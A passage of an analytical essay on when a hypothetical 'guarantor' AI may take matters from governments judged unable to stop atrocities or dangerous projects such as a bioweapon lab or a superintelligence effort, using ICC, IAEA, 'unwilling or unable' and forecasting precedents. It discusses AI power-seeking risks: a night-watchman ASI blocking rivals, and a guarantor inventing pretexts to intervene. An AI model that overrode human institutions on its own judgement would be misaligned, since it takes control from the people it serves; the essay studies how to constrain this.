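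The case for the majority rests partly on Israel's own choices. The Prosecutor argued that Israel could have asked for a deferral in 2021, knew after October 2023 that his investigation covered the new war, and dealt with the Court on that understanding. He also warned that states could use repeated notices to delay investigations and shield suspects. Al-Haq, a Palestinian rights group that takes a side in the dispute, argues in *International Criminal Court Appeal Chamber's Comprehensive Rejection of Israel's Article 18(1) Notification* (2025) that Israel was trying to split one continuing situation into periods of its own choosing. Israel can still challenge the individual cases on the ground that it is investigating them itself.

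The majority's reading of the referral is convincing, and an investigation that had to stop whenever a war escalated would be of little use to victims. But the critics are more persuasive about the purpose of a notice, because telling a state in 2021 about settlements and an earlier war did little to help it investigate an alleged policy of starvation in 2023. Lordkipanidze's rule would address much of this concern, although he did not think the facts before him required a new notice.

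### Notices and deadlines for a guarantor

At the ICC, a new notice gives states another month to respond and may lead to a long pause in the investigation, which explains why the Prosecutor resisted issuing one. A guarantor can update a notice within seconds and with almost no effort, so it should do so whenever it learns something the domain needs to know. It can decide separately whether to give the domain more time.

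A useful test is whether the domain's existing plan, if it works, would also deal with the new events. If the militia attacks a third village on the same side of the river, the police plan to retake the bridge still fits, and the original deadline should stand. Otherwise the militia could give its enemies' government more time by killing more people. If the army's own soldiers start killing villagers in the north, the police plan is irrelevant and the province needs a new notice and a new deadline, though that deadline could still be short.

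The ICC's "general parameters" would be too vague for the first notice. A police chief warned only of violence in the south wouldn't know where to send his trucks. The notice should identify the people at risk, the place, the suspected source of the harm, when the harm will become irreversible, and what the guarantor will do if nothing changes. A Prosecutor at the start of an investigation may not know these details, but a guarantor that is ready to intervene has to know most of them. It could still withhold an informant's name, as Article 18 allows, or notify the governor instead of a police commander who might warn the militia.

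The domain's deadline must depend on how soon the harm becomes irreversible. Let *T* be the time until then, *r* the time the guarantor needs to stop the harm, and *m* a margin for error in both estimates. The domain then has *T − r − m* to act. Suppose a militia in a province threatens to shoot its captives in five days. If the guarantor needs an hour to stop it and allows a day for error, the province gets almost four days. A guarantor that needed two days could give the province only two. The guarantor's superior ability therefore helps the domain, because a faster guarantor can wait longer.

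### When the killing takes five days and the government needs ten

Steady killing is harder, because people die during every hour of waiting. Suppose a militia has surrounded a valley of 1,000 people and is killing 200 a day, so everyone will be dead in five days. The governor asks for ten days to bring troops over the mountains. The request may be honest, and ten days may be fast for a human army on those roads, but neither ten days nor a compromise of seven would save anyone in the valley.

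The guarantor could make a final finding of inability at once, since the governor has in effect conceded that the province lacks the time to stop the killing. But a finding that covers the whole matter would also put the guarantor in charge of disarming the militia, making arrests and perhaps setting the terms of a settlement, and the province may be able to handle all of these in ten days.

A holding measure would separate these tasks. The guarantor keeps the militia away from the villagers for ten days while the province's troops are on their way, for example by remotely disabling the militia's vehicles and weapons and restoring them later. If the troops arrive and take over, the guarantor withdraws without making a final finding. If they don't, it can make that finding on much better evidence.

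Assume that the governor's plan has a 70% chance of working if the villagers are still alive when the troops arrive, and that the guarantor can stop the militia almost immediately. The outcomes are roughly these:

| Guarantor's choice | Further deaths | Who deals with the militia |
|---|---|---|
| Wait ten days | 1,000 | Nobody in time |
| Make a final finding now | Close to 0 | The guarantor |
| Hold the militia back completely for ten days | Close to 0 | The province (70%) or the guarantor (30%) |
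| Hold it back, but stop only 95% of the killing | About 100 | The province (70%) or the guarantor (30%) |

A complete hold saves as many lives as a final finding and probably leaves the province in charge. Under a partial hold, ten people still die each day, and preserving the governor's role is not worth a hundred lives. If the guarantor cannot make the hold nearly complete, it should take over the rescue at once, then return the rest of the matter to the province.

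The law offers some support for acting before a final decision. Under Article 18, the Prosecutor may ask the judges for permission to preserve evidence while a state has the matter or a ruling is pending, but only in exceptional cases where the evidence might otherwise be lost. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, can go further. In January 2020 it ordered Myanmar to prevent acts of genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, years before it could decide whether Myanmar had committed genocide. To make the order, the court had to find a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm. It told Myanmar to report back within four months and then every six months.

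These precedents support provisional measures in general more than they support a guarantor's use of force. The Prosecutor may only preserve evidence, and the judges in the Myanmar case left the state to carry out their order. A guarantor would itself use force, before any final finding, in a domain it has promised to leave alone, so the promise would have to include this exception from the start. The guarantor should have to show that irreversible harm within its mandate is imminent and that the domain cannot stop it in time. This is a narrower claim than saying the domain has failed in the matter as a whole.

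A hold could also become permanent through repeated renewals, much as protecting Benghazi turned into seven months of air strikes. The hold should end automatically on the date the domain requested, and the guarantor should need a full finding to continue it. Some measures are also less reversible than they look. The guarantor can switch a truck back on, but it cannot undo a fighter's death or the harm done when a ten-day bridge closure stops ambulances. If two armed groups are fighting over a town, freezing their positions may decide who governs it. Armed groups may also provoke atrocities in the hope of getting the guarantor's help.

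In the province with the two villages, the two days the police chief asked for could mean one or two more nights like the first, even if he is right about his units. The guarantor can disable the militia's weapons until the two days are up and see whether the police cross the bridge, so it doesn't have to decide that morning whether the chief is sincere or whether his officers will obey.

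## Dangerous projects that a government cannot or will not stop

Nobody in the province could have missed the massacre in the two villages. Suppose instead that a dozen biologists in a warehouse outside the provincial capital are altering an influenza virus so that it spreads easily and kills a third of the people it infects. They have not hurt anyone yet, and both their neighbours and the provincial government believe they make chicken vaccines.

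The harm has not happened yet, so a guarantor that wants to prevent it can show people only a forecast. The harm may also be irreversible. No police force can contain a virus once it is circulating, so a guarantor that waits until the government is "manifestly failing" will act too late.

The province's inaction is also poor evidence of failure, because it has had nothing to act on. In a 1949 case about mines in the Corfu Channel, the International Court of Justice held that a state that controls its territory does not necessarily know of every unlawful act there.

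An unsafe superintelligence project could be equally hard to find. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty against such projects for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, warns that foreign intelligence services may be unable to see inside military facilities. A civilian government might not be able to see inside its own military's facilities either. If ministers are running the project, they are unwilling to stop it, and giving the government more time will not help. The harder case is a government that would stop the project if it found out early enough.

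### Force against armed groups in another state's territory

The closest legal precedent is the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, which concerns rebels and terrorists. Under this doctrine, a state attacked by an armed group based in another state may strike the group there without the host state's consent if the host is unwilling or unable to suppress the threat.

Deeks (2012), in *Unwilling or Unable*, traces the doctrine to the law of neutrality, under which a state at war could attack enemy forces that a neutral country failed to expel. Today the test is part of deciding whether a state needs to use force in self-defence against a group based in another country. If that country will deal with the group itself, force is unnecessary and therefore unlawful.

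Deeks complained that states had used the phrase for a long time with almost no discussion of what it required. She collected 39 incidents from nearly two centuries and proposed that the state under attack should:

- seek the host's consent or cooperation before using force alone
- consider how serious and how imminent the threat is
- ask the host to deal with the group, and allow a reasonable time for this
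- assess the host's control of the area and the capacity of its forces
- assess the host's plan, if it offers one
- consider how the host responded to earlier requests

What counts as a reasonable time depends on how imminent the threat is. Deeks argues that, when in doubt, the state under attack should accept the host's plan and reconsider if it proves insufficient. The plan does not have to ensure the capture of every member of the group, since even a strong army rarely manages that. This test is close to the fixed standard that a guarantor needs, because it measures the host against what a competent state could do.

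She would excuse a state from asking the host first if the request could undercut the state's defence, for example because the host might warn the group. American officials gave a similar reason for not telling Pakistan about the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden. A guarantor might need the same exception if the province's deputy health minister were paying for the warehouse, although it could often tell the governor instead.

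Two governments can disagree, on the same facts, about whether one of them is able and willing to stop a threat. In 2002 Russia used force against Chechen rebels in Georgia's Pankisi Gorge, on the ground that Georgia was unable or unwilling to suppress them. Georgia answered that it had told Russia in detail what its own forces were planning. The United States had also announced a programme that April to train and equip the Georgian army. It criticised the Russian bombing, although it uses the "unable or unwilling" doctrine itself.

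The doctrine became prominent during the war against the Islamic State. On 23 September 2014 the United States (2014) told the Security Council that the Syrian government "cannot and will not" confront the group's safe havens effectively. The United States had not asked Syria for consent, the step Deeks puts first. In its *Identical letters dated 25 November 2014 from the Permanent Representative*, the United Kingdom (2014) reported that it was supporting the collective self-defence of Iraq, which had requested help. Iraq's request explains why other states could defend it, but Iraq could not consent on Syria's behalf.

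The American wording runs together inability and unwillingness, which a guarantor would have to separate before choosing its response.

International lawyers disagree about whether the "unwilling or unable" doctrine is law. No treaty on the use of force contains the phrase, and *Unwilling or unable test*, a journal article, notes that it is absent from legal instruments generally. (The Rome Statute uses similar words, but to decide which court tries a suspect.) Custom can also make law, if states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. According to Opinio Juris' *Do Attacks on ISIS in Syria Justify the “Unwilling or Unable” Test?* (2014), Deeks admitted that she had found no case in which states clearly said they followed the test for that reason. A later post, *The Absence of Practice Supporting the “Unwilling or Unable” Test* (2015), finds that Deeks's article cites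 only two states, Britain and the United States, as officially endorsing the test for armed groups. It objects to counting Jordan or Qatar as supporters merely because they bombed the Islamic State in Syria.

Chachko and Deeks (2016), in *Which States Support the 'Unwilling and Unable' Test?*, argued in effect that a growing number of states accept the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. Blum and Goldberg (2022), in *The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine*, found that opponents still argued that it has no place in existing international law. A guarantor could therefore borrow ideas from the doctrine, but the doctrine would give it little authority.

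The most serious objection is that the state that wants to use force usually decides alone whether the host has failed. Deeks accepts this because there may be no time to wait for the Security Council. The host can still influence the decision by acting against the group or supplying information, and the Council can judge the matter afterwards, though it has little power to enforce its view. She also admits that her factors favour intervening states, because she drew them largely from those states' own justifications. She answers that a more detailed test would restrain even the states that shaped it. That is plausible when the intervening state risks damage to its reputation or retaliation by the host, but a guarantor AI might face neither risk.

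The doctrine also treats a state that shelters terrorists the same as one too weak to expel them. The first has arguably given up some of its claim to be left alone, but the second has done nothing wrong and keeps its full claim, which the intervening state overrides anyway. For the same reason, a guarantor that finds a province unable to stop a dangerous project should not treat the finding as blame or use it to punish anyone.

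Even if the doctrine were settled law, it would not clearly cover the warehouse. Deeks assumes that the armed group has already attacked and is about to attack again, but the biologists have not attacked anyone.

### When inspectors cannot tell

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a dangerous project exists. Nuclear inspectors have a formal finding for cases where they cannot rule one out. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they have not diverted any of it to weapons.

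In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, a resolution of 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran had breached its inspection agreement by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. On the separate question of diversion, it found only that the Agency was "not able to verify" that none had taken place.

IAEA inspectors had concluded that Iran failed to declare nuclear material at three locations. At one of them, Turquzabad, Iran had kept material or contaminated equipment from an old programme until 2018, and nobody outside Iran knew where it had gone after that. The inspectors could not determine whether the material from the three locations had gone into declared stocks, no longer existed or was still outside their control. The IAEA's Board did not find that Iran had diverted anything to a weapon.

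Even with this weaker finding, the Board declared that the lack of assurance raised questions for the Security Council. It said Iran had to explain uranium particles at two sites, disclose where the missing items were, hand over documents and let inspectors take samples.

A guarantor could do the same with the warehouse. If it sees suspicious orders for DNA but cannot see inside, it can find that it cannot verify what the biologists are making, and specify which rooms and records it would need to inspect to settle the question. That should justify a request for an inspection and, if the province refuses, more pressure. It should not count as a finding of failure, because there will always be thousands of harmless things that a guarantor cannot verify.

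The Iranian case also shows that a careful finding may have little control over what follows. The resolution passed with 19 votes on a board of 35, with China, Russia and Burkina Faso against, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site, the German broadcaster DW reported. The Board had stressed its support for diplomacy, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the day after the vote, and the United States joined in nine days later.

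The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants, but much of the enriched uranium probably survived. In November 2025 the IAEA's Director General told the Board that access to verify it was "long overdue", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In June 2026 the Board ordered Iran to declare its remaining stocks. Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026) reports that, a year after the attacks, Iran had neither told inspectors what had become of the material nor let them return to the bombed sites. The attacks set the enrichment programme back but left inspectors knowing less about the uranium. A guarantor that destroyed the warehouse could likewise lose track of a few vials of virus.

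### Too slow to stop it

Suppose the guarantor does establish what the biologists are making, and the provincial government sincerely wants to stop them. Whether it can is then largely a question of time. Let *D* be the time the province needs to detect the project, *C* the time it needs to decide what to do, and *E* the time it needs to enforce the decision. Let *T* be the time until the harm becomes irreversible. If all of these run from the day the work begins, the province is unable when:

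*D* + *C* + *E* > *T*

Suppose a group of biologists needs 90 days to finish a virus. Health inspectors would notice them after 30 days. Experts, prosecutors and the cabinet would take another 45 days to agree on a raid, and the police would take 30 more to find protective suits and a team that can make the laboratory safe. The police would arrive on day 105, 15 days too late, even though nobody had been lazy or corrupt.

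If the guarantor shares what it knows and cuts detection to 10 days, the total falls to 85 days, and the province can stop the project with five days to spare. Those five days are exactly enough if the guarantor needs one day to step in after a failed raid and allows four for error.

Nuclear inspection is a partial precedent for measuring an institution's ability to act by how quickly it acts. The IAEA has goals for how soon it should detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of material, roughly enough for one bomb. The IAEA (2025) recounts that it reminded Iran of these goals in July 2025, while inspections were interrupted. For highly enriched uranium the goal is one month, because a state could turn the material into bomb components within weeks. But the goal covers only detection. In June 2020 the IAEA's Board passed its first resolution urging Iran to cooperate over the undeclared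 sites, and it found Iran non-compliant five years later. Even excellent detection would not be enough in a domain where decisions take that long.

The weak point in the definition is *T*. A province can time its own police in an exercise, but nobody has timed these biologists making this virus. Suppose the guarantor's honest view is that they could finish on any day between day 30 and day 150, with each day equally likely. The middle of that range is 90 days, but the guarantor could defend other readings:

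| Reading of the forecast | Time left | Province alone (105 days) | With shared intelligence (85 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest plausible date | 150 days | Able | Able |
| Middle of the range | 90 days | Unable | Able |
| Date with a 5% chance that the virus is ready sooner | 36 days | Unable | Unable |

On the most cautious of these readings, the province would have to decide and enforce its decision in 26 days instead of 75, even with the guarantor's help. If the guarantor also allows for the possibility that the biologists may already have finished, no government counts as able to stop the project.

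If the guarantor uses the middle of the range and lets the province take its 85 days, there is about a 46% chance that the virus will be ready first. With a pandemic at stake, even a guarantor acting in good faith would lean towards the early dates, as the cautious reading does. A guarantor looking for an excuse to intervene would do the same, and nobody could tell the two apart from the finding alone.

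Estimates for superintelligence vary even more. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research run from 2028 to 2033, which is a little over one year to about seven years from the end of 2026. A single discovery can also eliminate much of that time. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

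A holding measure would make the guarantor less dependent on the forecast. If the guarantor disables the laboratory's equipment early, the province can finish its work whether the original date was day 36 or day 150. But the guarantor should need strong evidence against this particular laboratory, because otherwise the same reasoning would let it disable the equipment of every laboratory in the province.

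### States that cannot enforce AI limits at home

Scher and colleagues address weak enforcement mainly by requiring states to enforce effectively. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), each member must create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the limits on research. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, obliges each state to "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence within its borders. Under that wording, a government that tries to stop a project and fails is in breach, just like one that shelters it. The drafters' reason is that nobody, anywhere, can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. But a government that expects the same treatment for weakness as for cheating has a reason to hide its weakness, even though admitting it early would save time.

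The deadlines in both versions are far shorter than the ICC's month. A state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the treaty's Executive Council then calls for a short-notice inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. Inspectors could reach the site about a week after the complaint if the Council decided at once.

In the newer version, though, the Council can approve an inspection only by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The earlier version requires only a majority of a fifteen-member council. The change may make the treaty easier for the two countries to accept, but it means the deadlines offer little protection where the most advanced AI is developed.

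Both versions also let a single state take "Protective Actions" on "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. These range from hacking to military strikes on AI hardware. The drafters justify them as self-defence, which they argue may have to be pre-emptive. This goes well beyond Deeks's case, in which a group has already attacked. Except in emergencies, the state must try measures such as sanctions first. It must publish its reasons and stop once the threat is gone, and the Council reviews the action.

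The article on Protective Actions does not explicitly require a state to check whether the host government could stop the project itself. It does require the action to be "necessary", and since Deeks derives her own test from necessity, a lawyer could argue that the word implies this check. Stating the check explicitly would be safer. The article could require a state planning a strike to ask the host to act first, unless the request would warn the people running the project.

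*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) starts from nuclear enforcement, in which states respond only collectively. The penalties it suggests for AI include trade restrictions and chips that deactivate themselves when someone exceeds a computation limit. Such chips could cut *E* from weeks to almost nothing, even in a country with a weak police force.

Another approach is to lengthen *T*. The verification measures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) are meant to make violations far harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than a hundred times as long. A 90-day run would then take about 25 years, long enough for almost any government to notice and act.

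Without such measures, governments are becoming less able to stop dangerous projects. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of specialised AI chip, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They report that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, about five chips could do after one year what 16 can do now, and a single chip would be enough after three years. A government could therefore become unable to stop dangerous projects even if it kept the same inspectors and laws.

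In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level at which a policy stops working. They find that existing proposals concentrate on keeping control of monitored computing power and give less attention to finding unmonitored computing power, which a secret project would use. The proposals are therefore weakest on detection, where a guarantor could save the most time by sharing intelligence.

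*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts nine dedicated AI regulators, of which five, including Britain's AI Security Institute, have no enforcement powers. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI systems, but only the European Union's can act on what it finds. In the other ten, evaluators who discovered a dangerous project would have to persuade another authority to stop it. That adds to *C*, but it doesn't prove that a government is unable to stop the project, because police may be able to close a data centre under ordinary law.

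*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes long-term help for the least-developed regions and reputational penalties for states that break the rules. Both make sense, but reviewers would have to determine whether a state is unable or unwilling to comply before deciding which to apply.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* avoids all of these questions by letting the AI block or audit rival systems without first checking whether local institutions could. There is a good argument for this, since a rival could take away the night watchman's ability to protect anyone, and if *T* is unknowable, any wait may be too long. But the night watchman would then judge threats to its own supremacy, with no duty to let a competent government handle them.

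States could agree to regular audits in advance, as most have agreed to nuclear inspections, so these audits would not require a finding of failure. But before blocking a run, the guarantor should have to show that the domain could not stop it in time, even with the audit results.

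## Turning inability into a standard that can be checked

In the case of the biologists in the warehouse, the guarantor could have used the same forecast to defend almost any deadline, and nobody outside could have told whether it was being cautious or making an excuse to act. The people who write its mandate can reduce this freedom by deciding in advance what counts as inability and who can check it. They could set a numerical threshold for finding inability, list factors for the guarantor to weigh, or leave the question to its judgement and require it to give reasons.

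### Numerical triggers

American bank supervisors have worked with numerical triggers since 1991, when Congress passed a law on "prompt corrective action" after supervisors had spent a decade letting failing savings banks stay open. The law sorts banks by their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. As a bank's capital ratio falls, its supervisor must impose stricter limits on it. If tangible equity falls to 2% of assets, the supervisor normally has 90 days to put the bank into receivership or conservatorship or justify another course. If the accounts are honest, anyone who has them, including the bank, can check the ratio without asking the supervisor.

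A province would want that kind of predictability, but the triggers have a disappointing record in banking. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2011 that they had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund during the financial crisis. A bank's capital tends to fall only after it has made its bad loans. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised at the end of 2022, and in March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion in one day.

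Supervisors can also help a bank appear to meet a capital threshold it has missed. In May 2008 IndyMac, a Californian savings bank that failed that July, received $18 million from its parent company. The Treasury's inspector general found that a senior official at IndyMac's supervisor had let the bank record the money as if it had arrived by 31 March, which kept the bank in the "well capitalised" category for that quarter.

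A trigger for the guarantor could go wrong in the same ways. Suppose a province counts as unable when fewer than 60% of its police report for duty. In the province with the two villages, two thirds have reported, so it counts as able even though the militia holds the only bridge. A trigger of a hundred deaths would be relevant, but like bank capital it would register the damage late, because the guarantor could not act until a hundred people had died.

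Automatic triggers make more sense where a false alarm does less harm. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) helps run VIEWS, a public system that forecasts deaths in armed conflict. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), an annual project report, describes work with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization on a conflict index that would help release money before a food crisis. The partners want the forecasts to enter the decision automatically, as in insurance that pays out when an index crosses a set level. If the index is wrong, a district receives money that another needed more. That harm is real, but much smaller than the harm of taking a matter away from a province that was handling it.

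### Lists of factors

The United Nations' *Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes* (2014) lists fourteen risk factors, each with indicators. Eight apply to atrocity crimes in general, and six are specific to genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. The factor closest to inability is the weakness of state structures. Its indicators include police and courts without enough resources or training, and security forces that civilians do not effectively control.

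Outside researchers can check many of these indicators using budgets, laws and interviews, and a government can dispute them one by one. Readers can also use the list to spot omissions, such as a finding that doesn't cover who controls the police.

The Framework explains that more factors usually mean more risk and that not all of them need be present, but it sets no weights and no threshold. Two analysts can therefore agree on every indicator and still disagree about how much risk a country faces. Some factors also conflict. A large, well-armed police force counts in a government's favour under the factor for state structures, but against it under the factor for the capacity to commit atrocities. Deeks's list of factors for the use of force against armed groups has the same weakness, since a state that wants to strike can emphasise whichever factors support doing so.

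The UN also wrote its Framework for early warning, to estimate the risk of atrocity crimes. Its list can help with the narrower question of whether four thousand police can get past one militia by Wednesday, mainly by reminding people what evidence to collect.

### Judgement with reasons

"Manifestly failing" and the ICC's "unavailability" both depend mostly on judgement. Whoever applies them can consider facts that no drafter foresaw, such as that the militia's commanders trust a particular priest. Judges on appeal, or critics, can check whether the reasons fit the facts, but usually only after the decision. Until then, people in the domain have to guess how the standard will be applied. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor tries to reduce the guesswork by publishing its non-binding policies and circulating drafts for comment.

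An open-ended standard can also let a decision-maker avoid an unwelcome finding. During the genocide in Rwanda, American officials avoided the word "genocide" for weeks. A Pentagon discussion paper of 1 May 1994 warned that a finding of genocide could commit the government to actually "do something".

A guarantor could also probably write persuasive reasons for either conclusion, so reviewers should give little weight to how convincing its reasons sound. They should look instead for factual claims and predictions that they can test.

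The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that detailed rules are worth the effort of writing when the same situation comes up often. Banks fail often and in similar ways, but massacres differ too much for a mandate to specify in advance which bridge or police chief will matter. By the first morning of a crisis, both the guarantor and the police chief know which bridge matters. The mandate can therefore set a fairly general standard, such as whether the province can protect the people at risk in time, and require the guarantor to turn it into checkable tasks with dates as soon as it gives notice. The province can then tell before the deadline whether it is meeting the standard.

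### Why a country's score says little about one case

The guarantor needs to know whether a particular institution can act at a particular time, such as one police force this week. Several organisations publish scores for government effectiveness or state fragility, and a guarantor could compile better ones, but any such score averages over a whole country and usually a whole year. Ability can even differ between cases in the same system. The ICC's judges found the Libyan judicial system unavailable for one suspect and available for another.

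Even a score for the right subject can mislead. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries on epidemic preparedness, with the United States first and the United Kingdom second. In 2020 both recorded more Covid deaths per head than most other rich countries. The index was based mainly on plans, laws and laboratories, but much of the outcome depended on whether governments used them well.

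Scores become less reliable once something depends on them. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when officials start using it for control. In the popular version of Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked about 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to start and run a company. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018. The index mostly examined a standard firm in a country's largest city or two, so a government could climb by speeding up procedures for such firms while changing little for other businesses. This would make the ranking less informative even if everyone reported honestly.

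The Bank's own figures were later found to be unreliable. A draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th, but staff altered the data, and the published edition ranked it 78th, the same as the year before. At the time, the Bank was seeking more capital from its members, including China. In 2021, a law firm investigating for the Bank's board reported that the staff had acted under pressure from the Bank's leadership. The person who was chief executive when the data were altered disputed this. The Bank then ended the index. A guarantor's measurements could be distorted in the same way if it, or whoever oversees it, wanted a particular answer, even without any deception by the province.

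Country scores are properly used to decide where to look first. They can also supply a starting probability before anyone has examined the case, and that probability matters a great deal.

### How often a positive result would be wrong

Suppose a guarantor screens 10,000 threats that local police usually handle, and the police would fail in 2% of them. Its test for inability correctly flags 90% of the cases where the police would fail, and wrongly flags only 5% of those where they would cope.

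The test correctly flags 180 of the 200 domains that would fail and wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 that would cope. A positive result is therefore right in 180 of 670 cases, or about 27%. False alarms outnumber real failures because the police would have coped in nearly all the domains.

A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's:

| Evidence | Real failures found | False alarms | Chance that the domain would really fail |
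|---|---|---|---|
| One positive result | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Two positive results, independent | 162 | about 25 | 87% |
| Two positive results from the same data | 171 | 392 | 30% |

In the last row, the second test repeats 80% of the first test's false alarms and confirms 95% of its correct results, so it adds little evidence. Two analyses of the same satellite photographs could easily overlap this much, because smoke that hides a police convoy from one analyst also hides it from the other. A second copy of the guarantor, reading the same files and reasoning the same way, would add about as little. Messages between the officers would be much better evidence, because smoke over the depot doesn't affect them.

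How sure the guarantor needs to be depends on the cost of each error. Let *W* be the cost of a wrongful finding, *M* the cost of a missed failure and *p* the probability that the domain will fail. Acting costs (1 − *p*) × *W* on average and waiting costs *p* × *M*, so acting is better when:

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If missing a failure is four times as bad as wrongly finding one, the guarantor should act when the probability of failure exceeds 20%. One positive result puts that probability at 27%, so under this formula the guarantor would act even though it would be wrong about 73% of the time. That may be defensible when the alternative is a massacre, but a province that loses control this way has good reason to feel cheated.

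The formula assumes that the guarantor must decide now. If there is time for a second, independent test, it is usually better to run one. If a wrongful finding counts as 1 and a missed failure as 4, acting on one positive result gives a weighted total of 570, from 490 wrongful findings and 20 missed failures. Requiring two positive results lowers the total to about 177, from about 25 wrongful findings and 38 missed failures. However, the stricter rule misses 18 more failures, and people may die in each of them.

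The formula also gives poor results when the possible harm is enormous. If *M* is more than 49 times *W*, the threshold falls below 2%, and the guarantor should take over all 10,000 matters without testing anyone. A possible pandemic could easily be that much worse than a wrongful finding. The arithmetic is right, but the choice between taking over and doing nothing is too crude. Inspecting a laboratory harms a sound domain far less than losing control of the matter would, so inspection can have a low threshold while a full finding keeps a high one.

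Repeated testing also makes a false alarm likely, even when each test is very accurate. If the guarantor annually tests 50 domains where institutions are working, and each test has a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 39% in a year and more than 99% over ten years. A guarantor that rechecked every province daily would reach that point sooner, unless it required more than one bad reading before making a finding.

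The starting probability also raises a question of fairness. If the police in a troubled region fail in 10% of such cases instead of 2%, the same single positive result means a 67% chance of failure instead of 27%. A province could then lose a matter on evidence that would not be enough elsewhere, because its neighbours have done badly. Ignoring the difference would make the guarantor less accurate. A reasonable compromise is to use regional records to decide whom to examine first, but to require evidence about the case itself that would be enough even with an ordinary starting probability. This will sometimes delay help in the places most likely to need it.

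### How good atrocity forecasting is

Real forecasts are much less accurate than the imaginary test. The Early Warning Project, run by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, ranks 168 countries each year by risk of a new mass killing. It defines a mass killing as armed groups deliberately killing at least 1,000 civilians from a particular group within a year. Its model identifies countries similar to those where mass killings began in the past.

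According to the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024), a new mass killing begins in about 1.4% of countries each year, and about two thirds of the countries where one begins are among the 30 that the model ranks as highest risk. This ranking is useful for deciding where to send analysts, but it would be a very poor trigger for action. The figures imply that only one or two of the 30 countries see a new mass killing in a given year, so about 95% of the alarms would be false.

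The next edition appeared in December 2025. The Wire's *India among top countries at risk of mass atrocities* reports that it ranked India fourth, and first among countries without a mass killing already under way, with a 7.5% chance of one by the end of 2026. Under the threshold formula, a guarantor should act in India on that figure alone if it considers a missed failure more than about twelve times as bad as a wrongful finding. The forecasters do not intend their results to be used this way, and the Early Warning Project's *About the Statistical Risk Assessment* calls them a starting point for discussion and further analysis. The model also used data from 2024, so its estimate did not reflect events in 2025.

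VIEWS makes finer forecasts, for each month and for squares of territory about 55 kilometres across. In a competition it organised, thirteen research institutions forecast deaths between July 2024 and June 2025 in fighting that involved a government. PRIO reported that, as of February 2025, the organisers' own benchmark was ahead of the more elaborate models. The benchmark roughly assumes that a place's near future will resemble its recent past. In the later results, the model in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) ranked first for the small squares, although it was better at predicting where people would be killed than when. In one of the paper's examples, the model gave only a minuscule chance of violence in a square where many people then died.

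Attacks on civilians, the kind of violence a guarantor would care about most, are especially hard to forecast. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) tested a neural network called HydraNet on conflict data from Africa. Given one map square where such an attack happened and one where none did, the network ranked the first as riskier about 88% of the time. Its average precision was only 0.162. That is some thirty times better than random guessing, which would score about 0.005, but it means that roughly one alarm in six is correct when someone works down the network's list from the riskiest square.

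Goldsmith and Butcher (2017) checked published genocide forecasts for 2011–15 against what happened. They pointed out that because genocide is so rare, forecasts are very likely to produce many false positives.

Language models can make serious errors when they rely on a country's reputation. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) gave two models 660 cases from 22 countries and asked whether the conflict would escalate. Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in every case from countries that English-language media rarely cover. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in the heavily covered countries and missed all five that occurred there. A simple regression did better than both, using eleven measures of recent events and no information about which country each case came from. Nemkova concludes that the models were sorting countries into types instead of forecasting. Both models date from 2024,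 and current ones may well do better, but a guarantor should have to pass this kind of test before anyone trusts its findings.

A guarantor might have far more information than these forecasters. It could know where the trucks are and would often need to look only a day ahead, so today's results don't limit how accurate it could be. Rare failures would still require a very accurate test. With a 2% starting probability of failure and a test that detects 90% of failures, a single positive result would be right 80% of the time only if the false-alarm rate were below about 0.5%.

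These systems also forecast whether violence will happen, but none forecasts whether the local police would stop it, and a finding of inability depends on that. A guarantor's error rate in predicting this would be hard to measure, because once the guarantor takes over, no one can observe what the police would have done.

### Who has to prove what

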